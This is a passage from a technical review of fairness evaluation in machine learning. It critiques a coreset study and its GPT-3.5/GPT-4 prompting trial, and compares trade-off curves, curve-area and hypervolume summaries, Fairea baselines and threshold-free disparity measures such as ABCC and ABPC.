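The average reductions are then 50% and 11%, somewhat below the published figures, perhaps because of rounding or a different weighting. Either way, the advantage over corrected rivals comes from the Crime and Drug datasets.

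Percentage reductions are also unstable when disparity is already low. On German Credit, the 10% in the table is a difference of about 0.002. The uncorrected k-means classifier has a DD of 0 there only because it gives everyone the same label, so a percentage reduction from it is undefined. The headline figures also leave out AUC, which on Crime is about 0.05 lower for FWC than for the average uncorrected competing method.

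### Adding coresets to the original data

A coreset can also supplement the original training data instead of replacing it. Xiong and colleagues generated half as many synthetic records as there were in the original dataset, or a fifth as many for Adult, and added them in small steps. They ordered the records by distance from the nearest cluster centre with the same group and outcome, and reported the amount that gave the best tradeoff.

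Again, each cell gives DD, AUC and t:

| Dataset | Original data only | With FWC, ε = 0.01 | With a uniform subsample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.12 / 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.13 / 0.68 / 0.34 | 0.12 / 0.69 / 0.33 |
| German Credit | 0.06 / 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.05 / 0.77 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.77 / 0.24 |
| Crime | 0.45 / 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Drug | 0.18 / 0.84 / 0.24 | 0.19 / 0.84 / 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.83 / 0.25 |

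Xiong and colleagues conclude that adding FWC records either raises performance or lowers disparity on every dataset except Drug. That is accurate, but most of the benefit is in performance. The largest fall in DD for any version of FWC is 0.02, on Crime, and all three versions slightly increase DD on Adult. The abstract's statement that FWC "improves downstream fairness" when added to existing data is therefore generous.

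The gain in performance also probably has little to do with FWC. On German Credit, AUC rises by 0.11 with either FWC records or a uniform subsample. The subsample only repeats training records the network already has, so it adds no information. The gain may simply come from more training steps.

On Drug, adding FWC records raised DD from 0.18 to between 0.19 and 0.21. Xiong and colleagues traced this increase to using gender as an input. When they removed gender from the network's features, adding FWC records reduced disparity. They infer that gender strongly predicts cannabis use in this dataset, possibly because of differences between the men and women that the data do not record. They think fixing this would require a fairness method that acts during training or on the finished predictions.

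Gender can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network also had gender as an input when it trained on the FWC coreset alone, and its DD on Drug was then only 0.05 to 0.08. Unlike the coreset, the augmented data still contain all the original records, with their original link between gender and cannabis use. Crime fits this explanation too, since DD is at most 0.16 with the coreset alone but at least 0.43 when the original records are included.

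### The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 trial

In a small final experiment, Xiong and colleagues used coresets as prompt examples for two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Both models are now long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The set-up came from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of the same two model families. It turned Adult records into sentences and gave the models the usual income prediction task. Xiong and colleagues used 200 test cases, chosen so that the base rate was 0.5 higher for men than for women, compared with 0.2 in the full dataset. A model with perfect accuracy would therefore have a DD of 0.5 on these cases.

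The experiment compared prompts with no examples, 16 demographically balanced examples, and 16 FWC examples. The limit on prompt length ruled out more examples. The models answered only yes or no, so their accuracy can be calculated but not their AUC, which requires a ranking. The last column below uses accuracy instead of AUC in the distance formula.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | DD | Distance |
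|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 53.6% | 0.040 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 balanced | 58.0% | 0.019 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 FWC | 55.0% | 0.010 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | none | 76.5% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 16 balanced | 74.4% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 16 FWC | 65.2% | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Xiong and colleagues report that FWC examples reduced disparity by 75% for GPT-3.5 and 35% for GPT-4, compared with no examples. The 75% figure means little because GPT-3.5 was right only slightly more than half the time and had almost no disparity to begin with. Its disparity fell by 0.03, which is no larger than the standard deviation of the FWC result.

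GPT-4's disparity fell substantially, by 0.15, but its accuracy fell by 11 points. Balanced examples achieved more than half of that reduction in disparity and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. They also have the better distance for both models, so this simpler method would do better on the score that Xiong and colleagues use elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues consider the 11-point loss similar to the one in *DecodingTrust*, but there 16 balanced examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy by less, from 85.5% to 78.0%, and its disparity by much more, from 0.71 to 0.38.

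The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the coresets, because the two sets of examples came with different instructions. The FWC prompt included a weight for each example and an instruction to treat heavily weighted examples as more important.

Later work suggests that prompting is a poor way to make this kind of prediction fair. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight prompting methods, which also used 16 examples, to eight conventional fairness methods. They did not test FWC. On Adult, prompting GPT-4o-mini gave an average gap of 0.154 between men's and women's selection rates and an average accuracy of 78.5%. The conventional methods averaged 0.108 and 83.4%. They also did better on average than GPT-5 and three other newer models.

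Li and colleagues found that measured disparity also depends heavily on the make-up of the test set. When they replaced an artificially balanced set of Adult records with a random sample, the average gap in selection rates for the prompting methods more than doubled. Xiong and colleagues' test set instead exaggerated the difference between men and women, so their DD values for GPT-4 are a poor guide to its disparity on ordinary Adult records.

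## The case for reporting the whole trade-off curve

Most fairness methods have an adjustable strength, so some researchers treat a method as a family of models, one for each setting, and want comparisons to cover the whole family. The result at a single setting partly reflects the judgment of whoever chose it. The distance score may not show which setting to choose, since on Crime, FWC's three tolerances gave the same score with slightly different balances of DD and AUC.

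Users of a classifier may also want to decide for themselves whether fairness or correct predictions should come first. d'Alosio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, object that most methods work as a black box, so stakeholders can't make this choice.

### Drawing the curve

To draw a performance-fairness curve, researchers train a model at each setting, plot its performance against its fairness, and keep only the models on the Pareto frontier. One end of the curve is usually the classifier without debiasing. *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a library of 14 debiasing methods in which a strength of zero means no correction.

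If one method's curve is better than another's along its whole length, that method is the better choice whatever the user's priorities. If the curves cross, the choice depends on those priorities. Shen and colleagues compare two methods on predicting occupations from biographies, where fairness is again 1 minus the gap in true positive rates. FairSCL adds a fairness term to the training loss, while nullspace projection repeatedly removes the parts of a text's representation that reveal the author's group. Among models with an accuracy of at least 0.70, nullspace projection reaches a fairness of about 0.95, compared with 0.89 for FairSCL. But FairSCL is more accurate among models with a fairness of at least 0.96, at 0.53 against 0.49.

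A curve can also show where a method stops working. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested penalties that push a network towards equal treatment during training. They report one AUC and one DD per method in a table, and also plot accuracy against DD as the weight of the penalty varies. In the table for Adult, their penalty gives an AUC of 0.902 and a DD of 0.024, while a rival that penalises the mutual information between predictions and gender gives 0.854 and 0.007. The curves show that the rival's DD rises abruptly once accuracy passes about 82%, while theirs stays under control until about 85%. A user who needs 84% accuracy could not learn this from the table.

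### Seven rules for choosing a setting

Researchers who want numbers rather than a plot usually pick one model from each curve. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues found many rules for choosing it in earlier work. Some researchers took the model with the lowest loss or the highest accuracy and ignored fairness. Others judged the curve by eye, minimised the distance to the ideal point, or set a limit on one measure and optimised the other.

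To find out how much the rule matters, Han and colleagues compared four methods on Bios, the dataset of biographies, which covers 28 professions. They defined four groups by combining gender with the wealth of the person's home country. One method was nullspace projection, and the other three were forms of adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the classifier's internal representation and the classifier is trained to prevent this. The "diverse" version uses several adversaries, and the "augmented" version also gives the adversary the true profession.

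They chose one setting per method with each of seven rules, using development data, and then calculated the distance from perfect accuracy and fairness on test data. Lower is better, and bold marks the best method in each row:

| Rule for choosing the setting | Nullspace projection | Adversarial | Diverse adversaries | Augmented adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
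| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

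Every method wins under at least one rule, so a researcher could make any of the four look best by choosing the rule.

Some of the rules pick models that few people would want. Under the highest-fairness rule, nullspace projection produces a model with perfect fairness but only 29.8% accuracy. Professors make up 30% of the training biographies, so this model probably labels everyone a professor. Under the highest-accuracy rule, all four methods produce models that are nearly the same as an uncorrected classifier, with accuracies between 81.3% and 81.5%.

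Noise probably explains part of the switching as well. On the development data, nullspace projection does not win under any of the rules, and four of the seven rows have a different winner. The differences are often about a point, while the selected models' accuracy and fairness often vary by several points between runs. The large differences are more convincing. Augmented adversaries beat diverse ones by a point under the lowest-distance rule but lose to them by 22 points under the highest-fairness rule.

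### The area under the curve

Han and colleagues propose using the area under the performance-fairness curve as a summary that needs no selection rule. A larger area is better. They call this measure AUC-PFC, but the name "curve area" avoids confusion with the AUC of the ROC curve.

The curve area is closely related to the distance score. Imagine a ray that starts at the ideal point and sweeps across the curve through a right angle. At each angle θ, the ray meets the curve at some model, and the length of the ray up to that model is its distance score, t(θ). The region between the ideal point and the curve has the area

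½ ∫ t(θ)² dθ

and the smaller this region is, the larger the area under the curve. Han and colleagues write the integral without the square and the half, but the area requires both.

On Bios, the areas under the trade-off curves (multiplied by 100) are 44.5 for diverse adversaries, 44.0 for augmented adversaries, 43.6 for ordinary adversarial training and 39.8 for nullspace projection. Diverse adversaries rank first by area, but augmented adversaries rank first when the comparison uses only each method's lowest-distance model.

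These differences are hard to interpret. Raising accuracy by one point along a stretch of curve that covers 40 points of fairness would add 0.004 to the area, so the 0.005 lead of diverse adversaries is worth little more than one point of accuracy along such a stretch. Han and colleagues say that a gain of 0.0001 is equivalent to one percentage point on both measures, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but that is only the area of a square with sides of one point, a fortieth of the gain along the whole stretch.

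The full area also counts models that nobody would use, such as one that labels everyone a professor. Han and colleagues therefore offer a partial version, which counts only the part of the curve that meets a minimum accuracy, a minimum fairness or a maximum distance. This makes the area more relevant to a particular user, but someone has to choose the limit, and that choice may change the ranking.

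### Fairea's baseline

Any method can lower DD by making the classifier worse, so it helps to know how much fairness a naive method would gain for the same loss of performance. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides a baseline for this comparison. It takes a trained classifier, replaces a random 10% of its predictions with the more common label, and measures accuracy and fairness again. It repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on, until every prediction is the same.

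For accuracy and DD, the expected result is a straight line. If the original classifier has accuracy A and disparity DD, the more common label has share M, and Fairea overwrites a share q of the predictions, then

new DD = (1 − q) × DD

new accuracy = (1 − q) × A + q × M

The plain network that Liu and colleagues trained on Adult has an accuracy of 85.6% and a DD of 0.165. Cutting DD to 0.024 with the Fairea baseline requires overwriting about 85% of the predictions with the low-income label, which is correct for about 75% of people in the dataset. Accuracy would then fall to about 77%. Their penalty reaches the same DD with an accuracy of 83.3%, more than six points above the baseline.

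Fairea sorts results into five regions:

| Region | Performance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | better | lower |
| Good trade-off | worse, but above the baseline | lower |
| Poor trade-off | worse, and below the baseline | lower |
| Inverted trade-off | better | higher |
| Lose-lose | worse | higher |

When a method's trade-off is good, Fairea also draws a vertical and a horizontal line from the method's point to the baseline and measures the area between these lines and the baseline. A larger area means a better trade-off.

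Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods. In 15% of cases the result was worse than the baseline, and in another 34% the method lowered accuracy and increased bias, a lose-lose result. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the test to 17 methods, eight tasks and seven types of model, and found lose-lose results in 25% of cases. The most reliable method was reweighting, which gives each training example a weight based on its group and label, and it achieved a win-win or a good trade-off in 77% of cases. But it had the best result in only 13% of scenarios, compared with 30% for Fairway, the method that was best most often.

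Fairea is good at exposing methods that achieve nothing, but it doesn't work for the difference between two groups' error rates, because giving everyone the same label can increase that difference. It also changes labels rather than scores, so it would need a different kind of overwriting to produce a baseline for AUC. Finally, it provides a baseline curve but doesn't trace each method's own curve, so someone still has to choose each method's setting.

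### Hypervolume and poor settings

Hypervolume is another way to summarise a set of models. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, calculate it from accuracy and DD at ten settings per method. They draw a rectangle to each model from a reference point in the worst corner of the chart, where accuracy is low and DD is high. The standard hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, and larger is better.

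A poor setting doesn't reduce this area, because its rectangle lies inside those of better models. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add an inverted hypervolume, for which smaller values are better. It uses rectangles drawn from a reference point near the ideal corner. A model that is accurate but unfair, or fair but inaccurate, produces a thin rectangle, while a model bad on both measures produces a large one.

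The two versions can disagree. GFB, the method that Sakata and Fukuchi propose, trains a network so that its decision thresholds are easy to adjust afterwards. FairBiNN trains some of a network's layers for accuracy and others for fairness, and EPO steers training towards a chosen balance of the two goals. FairBayes adjusts the thresholds of an ordinary network. On UTKFace, a set of face images, and COMPAS, the results were:

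| Method | UTKFace, standard | UTKFace, inverted | COMPAS, standard | COMPAS, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBiNN | 0.888 | 0.258 | 0.841 | 0.216 |
| GFB | 0.858 | 0.101 | 0.816 | 0.140 |
| EPO | 0.846 | 0.444 | 0.819 | 0.221 |
| FairBayes | 0.820 | 0.156 | 0.760 | 0.172 |

FairBiNN has the best standard hypervolume on both datasets but a much worse inverted hypervolume than GFB, so some of its settings give very good models and others give bad ones. Someone who can train and test ten models will discard the bad ones, but someone who can train only one or two may end up with a bad one.

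Hypervolume also depends on which methods are compared. Sakata and Fukuchi rescale accuracy and DD by the most extreme results of all the methods and runs, so adding one very bad method could change every other method's hypervolume. They tested the effect of moving the reference point, but not of adding or removing methods. Moving the reference point left the standard rankings unchanged on Adult and on CelebA, another set of face images, and changed them only slightly on the other two datasets.

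### An equal starting point

Two curves may differ because one method started with a better classifier rather than because it handles fairness better. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this has distorted many comparisons with post-processing, a simple method that gives each group its own threshold after training. They also fault researchers for usually requiring post-processing to equalise the groups' error rates exactly, while letting newer methods do so only approximately.

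Their remedy is "unprocessing". Suppose model A is more accurate than model B but less fair. Unprocessing keeps B's scores but resets its group thresholds to maximise accuracy, without any fairness constraint. The result, B*, is an unconstrained version of B that researchers can compare directly with A. If A is more accurate than B*, then A with suitable group thresholds should match or beat B's accuracy at B's level of fairness.

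Cruz and Hardt tested this by training about 11,000 models on data from US census and medical surveys. They trained 1,000 models for each dataset, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They left out German Credit, one of the four datasets in the coreset experiment, partly because its encoding makes it impossible to recover people's sex accurately.

For each census dataset, varying the group thresholds of the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing produced a curve that matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. In three of the five main tasks, this model had been trained with a fairness method. The method apparently helped by producing better scores, since unprocessing had removed its effect on the thresholds.

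These results concern equalized odds and tabular data, so they may not carry over to DD or to images. Sakata and Fukuchi's hypervolumes partly test this, because FairBayes applies group thresholds to demographic parity. On Adult, FairBayes has a standard hypervolume of 0.785, better than EPO (0.724) and FairBiNN (0.755) and slightly worse than GFB (0.801). On UTKFace and COMPAS, EPO and FairBiNN both beat it. Simple thresholds are therefore strongly competitive for DD too, but not always the best option.

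Using a separate threshold for each group complicates any comparison based on DD and AUC. It can bring almost any classifier's DD close to 0 without changing the classifier's scores, so an AUC calculated from those scores stays the same. On Crime, the classifier trained on K-Median coresets had an AUC of 0.91 and a DD of 0.45. With group thresholds, its distance score could fall from 0.46 to about 0.09, far below FWC's 0.22. Accuracy would usually fall when the thresholds moved, but AUC would not reflect the drop. Group thresholds also require the user to know each person's group and treat the groups differently, which a method that repairs the training data can avoid.

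### The reply from defenders of a single score

Reporting a whole curve can take much more computation than reporting a single point. EPO and FairBiNN need a newly trained model for every point, and on CelebA Sakata and Fukuchi report training times of about 76 and 37 minutes per model. A ten-point curve would therefore take nearly 13 hours for EPO and more than six for FairBiNN, before any repeat runs. GFB trains once, in about 50 minutes, and then needs a twentieth of a second to adjust its thresholds for ten settings. On small tabular datasets, training time is a weak excuse for leaving out the curve, since even EPO needs less than two minutes per model on Adult.

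The number of settings also has to be the same for every method. An extra model can enlarge a standard hypervolume but never shrink it, so a method with 50 settings has more chances to find a good result than one with three. Many of the coreset methods have no fairness setting, so their curve would be a single point.

Measuring an area instead of a distance still requires deciding how much fairness is worth. An area has the advantage that doubling the weight on DD doubles every area and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas the ranking by distance can change. But the choice of reference point acts much like a choice of weights. For a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a fairness of 0.9, a reference point at 0 on both measures gives a hypervolume of 0.8 × 0.9, and a small gain in fairness is worth 0.89 times as much as the same gain in accuracy. If the reference accuracy is 0.5 instead, the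 hypervolume is 0.3 × 0.9, and the gain in fairness is worth only 0.33 times as much.

Fairea's area also implies an exchange rate between accuracy and DD. When the baseline is a straight line, the area is a triangle whose size depends only on how far the model is above the line, so ranking by area is the same as ranking by accuracy minus a fixed multiple of DD. The multiple is the slope of the baseline, which for the plain network on Adult is (0.856 − 0.752)/0.165, or about 0.63. A different starting classifier would give a different multiple, even if views about fairness stayed the same.

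Defenders of a single score can also point out that a user deploys only one model from the curve. Good results at other settings help that user only if the requirements change. Sakata and Fukuchi give the example of a company that has to meet stricter fairness guidelines months after launching a product. A user with a fixed limit on DD can choose the model with the highest AUC that meets it. On Crime, before any correction of the rival methods, a limit of 0.30 would allow k-medoids, whose AUC of 0.88 is higher than that of any version of FWC, while a limit of 0.20 would rule out every method except FWC.

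## The case for measuring disparity at every threshold

Because DD depends on the threshold and AUC does not, moving the threshold changes the distance score even though the classifier and its scores stay the same. In the ten-person example:

| Threshold | People selected | DD | AUC | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.605 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.215 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.408 |
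| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.080 |

DD can increase as the threshold rises. It doubles between 0.65 and 0.75 because the only person from group 0 selected at 0.65 has a score of 0.7 and is not selected at 0.75. The best distance score comes from a threshold of 0.95, where the classifier selects nobody.

Any classifier has a demographic disparity (DD) of 0 if its threshold is above every score it outputs, because it then selects no one. The combined score t then equals 1 − AUC. On Crime, this would lower t from 0.46 to 0.09 for the classifier trained on K-Median coresets and from 0.22 to 0.17 for the strictest version of FWC, reversing their order. Separate thresholds for each group could lower t just as much for the K-Median classifier, but it would still select people.

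Xiong and colleagues probably used a threshold of 0.5 for every method, which rules out this kind of manipulation but doesn't make the comparison entirely equal. A network with generally low scores selects fewer people at 0.5 than one with high scores, and that alone can lower its DD. Xiong and colleagues report the gaps between selection rates but not the rates themselves, so it is hard to tell how much this affects the comparison.

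### Two measures without a threshold

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes two replacements for DD. (The lead author is not the Han who developed DTO.) The paper argues that a DD of 0 at one threshold does not establish demographic parity, because organisations often change the threshold after training. A college may lower its threshold in a year when it has more places, and a doctor may use a lower one for a patient with a family history of a disease.

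One replacement is the area between the groups' cumulative curves (ABCC):

ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx

F₀(x) and F₁(x) are the shares of each group with a score of x or less. The gap between these shares equals the gap between the selection rates at threshold x, so ABCC is the average DD over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the ten-person example, DD is 0.6 at every threshold between 0.45 and 0.55, which adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to ABCC. Adding up all the stretches gives an ABCC of 0.26.

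When the groups are the same size, it is quicker to sort each group's scores and pair them in order: 0.9 with 0.7, 0.8 with 0.45, 0.6 with 0.4, 0.55 with 0.2, and 0.3 with 0.1. The average difference within the pairs is again 0.26. This is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, the same kind of distance that FWC minimises between datasets. *findr* (2026), a credit-scoring method, uses it as a penalty during training, on the grounds that lenders' thresholds shift with their lending capacity, appetite for risk and regulatory requirements.

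The other replacement is the area between the groups' probability density curves (ABPC):

ABPC = ∫₀¹ |f₀(x) − f₁(x)| dx

A density curve is a smoothed histogram of a group's scores. ABPC is 0 if the two curves are identical and 2 if they don't overlap at all. It is harder to estimate than ABCC because it depends on how much the curves are smoothed. No two of the ten people have the same score, so without smoothing their ABPC is 2. A histogram with two bars, split at 0.5, gives 1.2. Han, Jiang and colleagues show that the mean squared error of their ABPC estimate shrinks at least as fast as N^(−4/5), where N is the number of people, compared with N^(−1) for ABCC. With 100 times as much data, the bound for ABPC is about 40 times smaller and the bound for ABCC is 100 times smaller.

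Both measures are zero only if the groups have equal selection rates at every threshold. Some researchers instead compare the groups' average scores, which can be equal even when selection rates differ. Han, Jiang and colleagues give an example with eleven people. In one group, four people score 0.4 and one scores 0.9, and in the other, all six score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.45 selects everyone in the second group and only one person in five from the first. The ABCC for this example is 0.16.

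### Existing methods under the new measures

To find out whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Han, Jiang and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network. One had no fairness correction, one had a penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores, and one used adversarial training. These are the averages over ten runs on Adult, with gender as the protected attribute:

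| Network | Accuracy | Difference in average score | DD | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.5% | 0.259 | 0.218 | 0.99 |
| Penalty | 85.0% | 0.013 | 0.156 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial | 76.3% | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.88 |

The penalty almost eliminates the difference in average scores but removes less than a third of DD. The results for the adversarial network seem to be an even stronger argument for the new measures, since its DD is almost 0 while its ABPC has hardly changed.

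However, the adversarial network's accuracy is only about a point higher than that of a classifier that labels everyone low-income. It probably selects almost nobody, which would explain the low DD. Men and women also have nearly the same average score, so the network's scores may be bunched so closely that tiny differences between the groups produce a large ABPC. The ABPC also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.43. ABCC does not support a large hidden disparity either, because the adversarial network had the best ABCC of the three in every comparison on census data, including this one.

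The results on ACS-Employment, a census dataset for predicting whether someone has a job, are more convincing. The penalty and adversarial networks have almost the same DD, at 0.010 and 0.012, but the penalty network's ABCC is 0.033, more than three times the adversarial network's 0.010. The penalty network still works as a classifier and is nearly as accurate as the uncorrected one. Its low DD at one threshold understates its average disparity across thresholds, though an average of 0.033 is still small.

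ABCC can also be steadier than DD. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, report both measures for uncorrected networks over ten runs:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | AUC | DD | ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | gender | 0.911 | 0.167 ± 0.007 | 0.184 ± 0.007 |
| German Credit | gender | 0.786 | 0.074 ± 0.044 | 0.049 ± 0.018 |
| Bank | age | 0.941 | 0.109 ± 0.043 | 0.106 ± 0.016 |
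| COMPAS | gender | 0.726 | 0.134 ± 0.025 | 0.058 ± 0.011 |

On Bank, a set of bank customers' records, the standard deviation is 39% of the mean for DD but only 15% for ABCC. A small shift in scores can move many people across a single threshold, but it changes ABCC less because ABCC averages over all thresholds. Relative to its mean, ABCC also varies less than DD on German Credit, but not on Adult or COMPAS.

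### What happens when the scores shrink

ABCC does not depend on a threshold, but it does depend on the scale of the scores. Halving every score in the ten-person example halves ABCC from 0.26 to 0.13. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, yet the distance score with ABCC in place of DD improves from 0.272 to 0.153. Dividing every score by 100 would lower the distance score to 0.08, the same value it has with DD when the classifier selects nobody. Both versions of the distance score improve because a threshold that selects nobody has zero disparity. After halving, the highest score is 0.45, so more than half of the thresholds in the ABCC average select nobody.

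Weak classifiers may benefit from this effect without any deliberate rescaling. On COMPAS, where the AUC is only 0.726, ABCC is less than half of DD. A classifier that can't separate the cases well tends to give most of them middling scores, so there is almost no disparity at many thresholds near 0 and 1.

Han, Jiang and colleagues propose that a good measure should not change when the scores are rescaled, but they prove this only for ABPC. The drawback is that ABPC ignores how far apart two groups' scores are. If every man scored 0.501 and every woman 0.500, ABPC would be 2, its maximum, while ABCC would be 0.001. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) defends sensitivity to scale for this reason. It compares a fairness measure to a measure of income inequality, which should approach zero as two incomes approach each other.

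The better choice depends on how an organisation uses the scores. A lender that based interest rates on them would charge these men and women almost the same. But if the lender funded only the half of applicants with the highest scores, the tiny difference could decide every case.

*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) offers a version of ABCC for rankings that rescaling does not affect. It replaces each score with the person's percentile in the whole population and then calculates the Wasserstein distance between the groups. In the ten-person example, the result is 0.30, which is the average DD when the classifier selects each number of people from zero to nine.

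This version pairs well with AUC. When one group has the higher selection rate at every threshold, the measure equals the probability that a random member of that group outranks a random member of the other, minus 0.5. In the ten-person example, the person from group 1 ranks higher in 20 of the 25 cross-group pairs, so the measure is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Its maximum is 0.5, so a distance score would have to double it to give it the same range as DD.

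### Trivial classifiers

DD, ABCC and ABPC do not measure whether a classifier is useful. All three are 0 if every person gets the same score. Every pair is then a tie, so AUC is 0.5, and t is also 0.5.

This happened almost exactly in the coreset experiment. On German Credit, the classifier trained on k-means output had a DD of 0.00 and an AUC of 0.51. Ranking the methods by DD alone would put it first, but the distance score, which includes AUC, correctly ranks it worst on that dataset, at 0.49.

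Still, the penalty is mild. On Crime, the classifier trained on K-Median coresets has an AUC of 0.91 and a distance score of 0.46. Giving every community the same prediction would yield a distance score of 0.50, only slightly worse, even though it requires no data and provides no information.

An ordinary classifier can have a worse distance score than a trivial one that gives every case the same score, for which t is 0.5. Han, Chi and colleagues trained networks on CelebA to predict whether people had labelled a face as attractive. The AUC was 0.867, but the selection rates for men and women differed by 0.524, so t is 0.54. Any classifier with a DD above 0.5 has a worse distance score than the trivial one, even if it ranks every case correctly. Some people might accept that result for a system with such unequal decisions, but anyone who reads a distance score should know the 0.5 baseline.

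Using AUC also detects only some trivial classifiers. With a threshold of 0.95, the classifier in the ten-person example gives everyone the same label, but its ranking is good and its distance score is 0.08. At that threshold, it is no more useful for selecting people than a classifier that gives everyone the same score.

### The weak baseline on Adult

In the coreset experiment, the network had an AUC of 0.66 on Adult when trained on all the training records, but 0.75 when trained on a coreset from one version of FWC, which had at most 2% as many records. The coreset is unlikely to contain more useful information about incomes than the full dataset. A random sample of the records also gave a higher AUC, 0.71, which suggests a problem with training rather than a special benefit of FWC.

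Han, Chi and colleagues' network provides a better reference. It has an AUC of 0.911 and a DD of 0.167 on Adult, so

t = √(0.089² + 0.167²) ≈ 0.19

This network has no fairness correction, yet on Adult it scores better than every method in the coreset experiment, where the best score was 0.26. The same is true on German Credit, where an AUC of 0.786 and a DD of 0.074 give a distance of 0.23, compared with 0.34 for the full-data network in the coreset experiment and 0.31 for the best method that shrank the data. Differences in features and data splits may explain part of the gap, but probably not a difference of 0.25 in AUC on Adult.

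The weak baseline network on Adult was probably mediocre in most runs. Occasional training failures can't explain its average AUC of 0.66, because a mix of runs at about 0.91 and runs at 0.5 with that average would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and Xiong and colleagues report 0.05.

The scale of the inputs may be the cause. Xiong and colleagues report Wasserstein distances in the millions for Adult and at least in the hundreds of thousands for German Credit, but below 7 for Crime and Drug. This suggests that the first two datasets kept features such as capital gains and loan amounts in their original units. Networks often train poorly when some inputs are thousands of times larger than others, and Han, Chi and colleagues standardised their numerical features before training. The network in the coreset experiment did much better on Crime and Drug, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.84 on the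 full data.

The weak baseline changes what the distance score measures. On Adult, the AUC term makes up 89% of t² for the full-data network and 93% for the best version of FWC, so differences in t mostly reflect how well the network happened to train rather than how fair it is. On Crime, by contrast, DD makes up 96% of t² for K-Median coresets.

### Requiring a minimum AUC

A simple safeguard is a minimum AUC. Golob and colleagues required an AUC above 0.6 before their causal cuts. Without such a rule, a failed generator can look fair. In 168 of 360 runs, one of their private generators produced records with only one outcome, and a classifier trained on such records can only give everyone the same label.

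It was sensible to apply the rule before the cuts. Excluding runs with a low AUC afterwards would have removed the worst results of any method that often ruined the classifier. But the rule therefore can't prevent a collapse caused by the cuts themselves. On Adult, the strictest cuts left average AUCs of 0.640, 0.535, 0.493 and 0.489 in the four families of generators, so three of the four fell below the minimum.

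Golob and colleagues therefore also tested how much disparity would fall from loss of performance alone. In a larger study of 11 datasets, they scrambled outcome labels in the synthetic records until the classifier lost as much AUC as it had from the cuts. With the TabPFN generator, this noise reduced disparity 98% as much as the strictest cuts did, and 82% as much as a milder set that spares causal paths through attributes considered legitimate, such as education. For diffusion models, the figures were 96% and 75%. Nearly all the reduction in disparity from the strictest cuts could thus have come from making the classifier worse.

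This comparison is more informative than a minimum AUC because it shows what a method adds beyond the effect of noise. A minimum of 0.6 would also have accepted the weak Adult baseline of 0.66. A better minimum would be set for each dataset, for example close to the AUC of a well-trained classifier on the real records.

### The cost of parity at every threshold

A nontrivial classifier can have equal selection rates at every threshold. In the ten-person example, one could replace each score with the person's rank within their own group, from 5 for the highest to 1 for the lowest. Any threshold would then select the same number of people from each group, so DD would always be 0. AUC would fall only from 0.92 to 0.90, and t would be 0.10.

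Unlike separate group thresholds, this method changes the scores used to calculate AUC, so AUC reflects the loss in utility. For example, a person in group 0 with a negative label and an original score of 0.4 now outranks a person in group 1 with a positive label and an original score of 0.55. The loss is small here because the classifier ranks people well within each group, but it could be much larger on real data. The method also requires knowing everyone's group.

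In *FROC*, Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2025) apply the every-threshold argument to error rates. They want the two groups to have similar true positive and false positive rates at every threshold, so the groups' ROC curves must be close together. Changing a trained classifier's outputs can't raise either curve, but replacing some of its decisions with random ones can lower the better curve towards the worse one. This reduces AUC, and their algorithm is designed to minimize the loss.

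### The reply that only one threshold is in use

Defenders of DD can reply that a deployed system uses one threshold at a time, and that its decisions, not its scores, affect people. In the ten-person example, DD is 0.6 at a threshold of 0.5, so an ABCC of 0.26 would understate the disparity that the rejected members of group 0 face.

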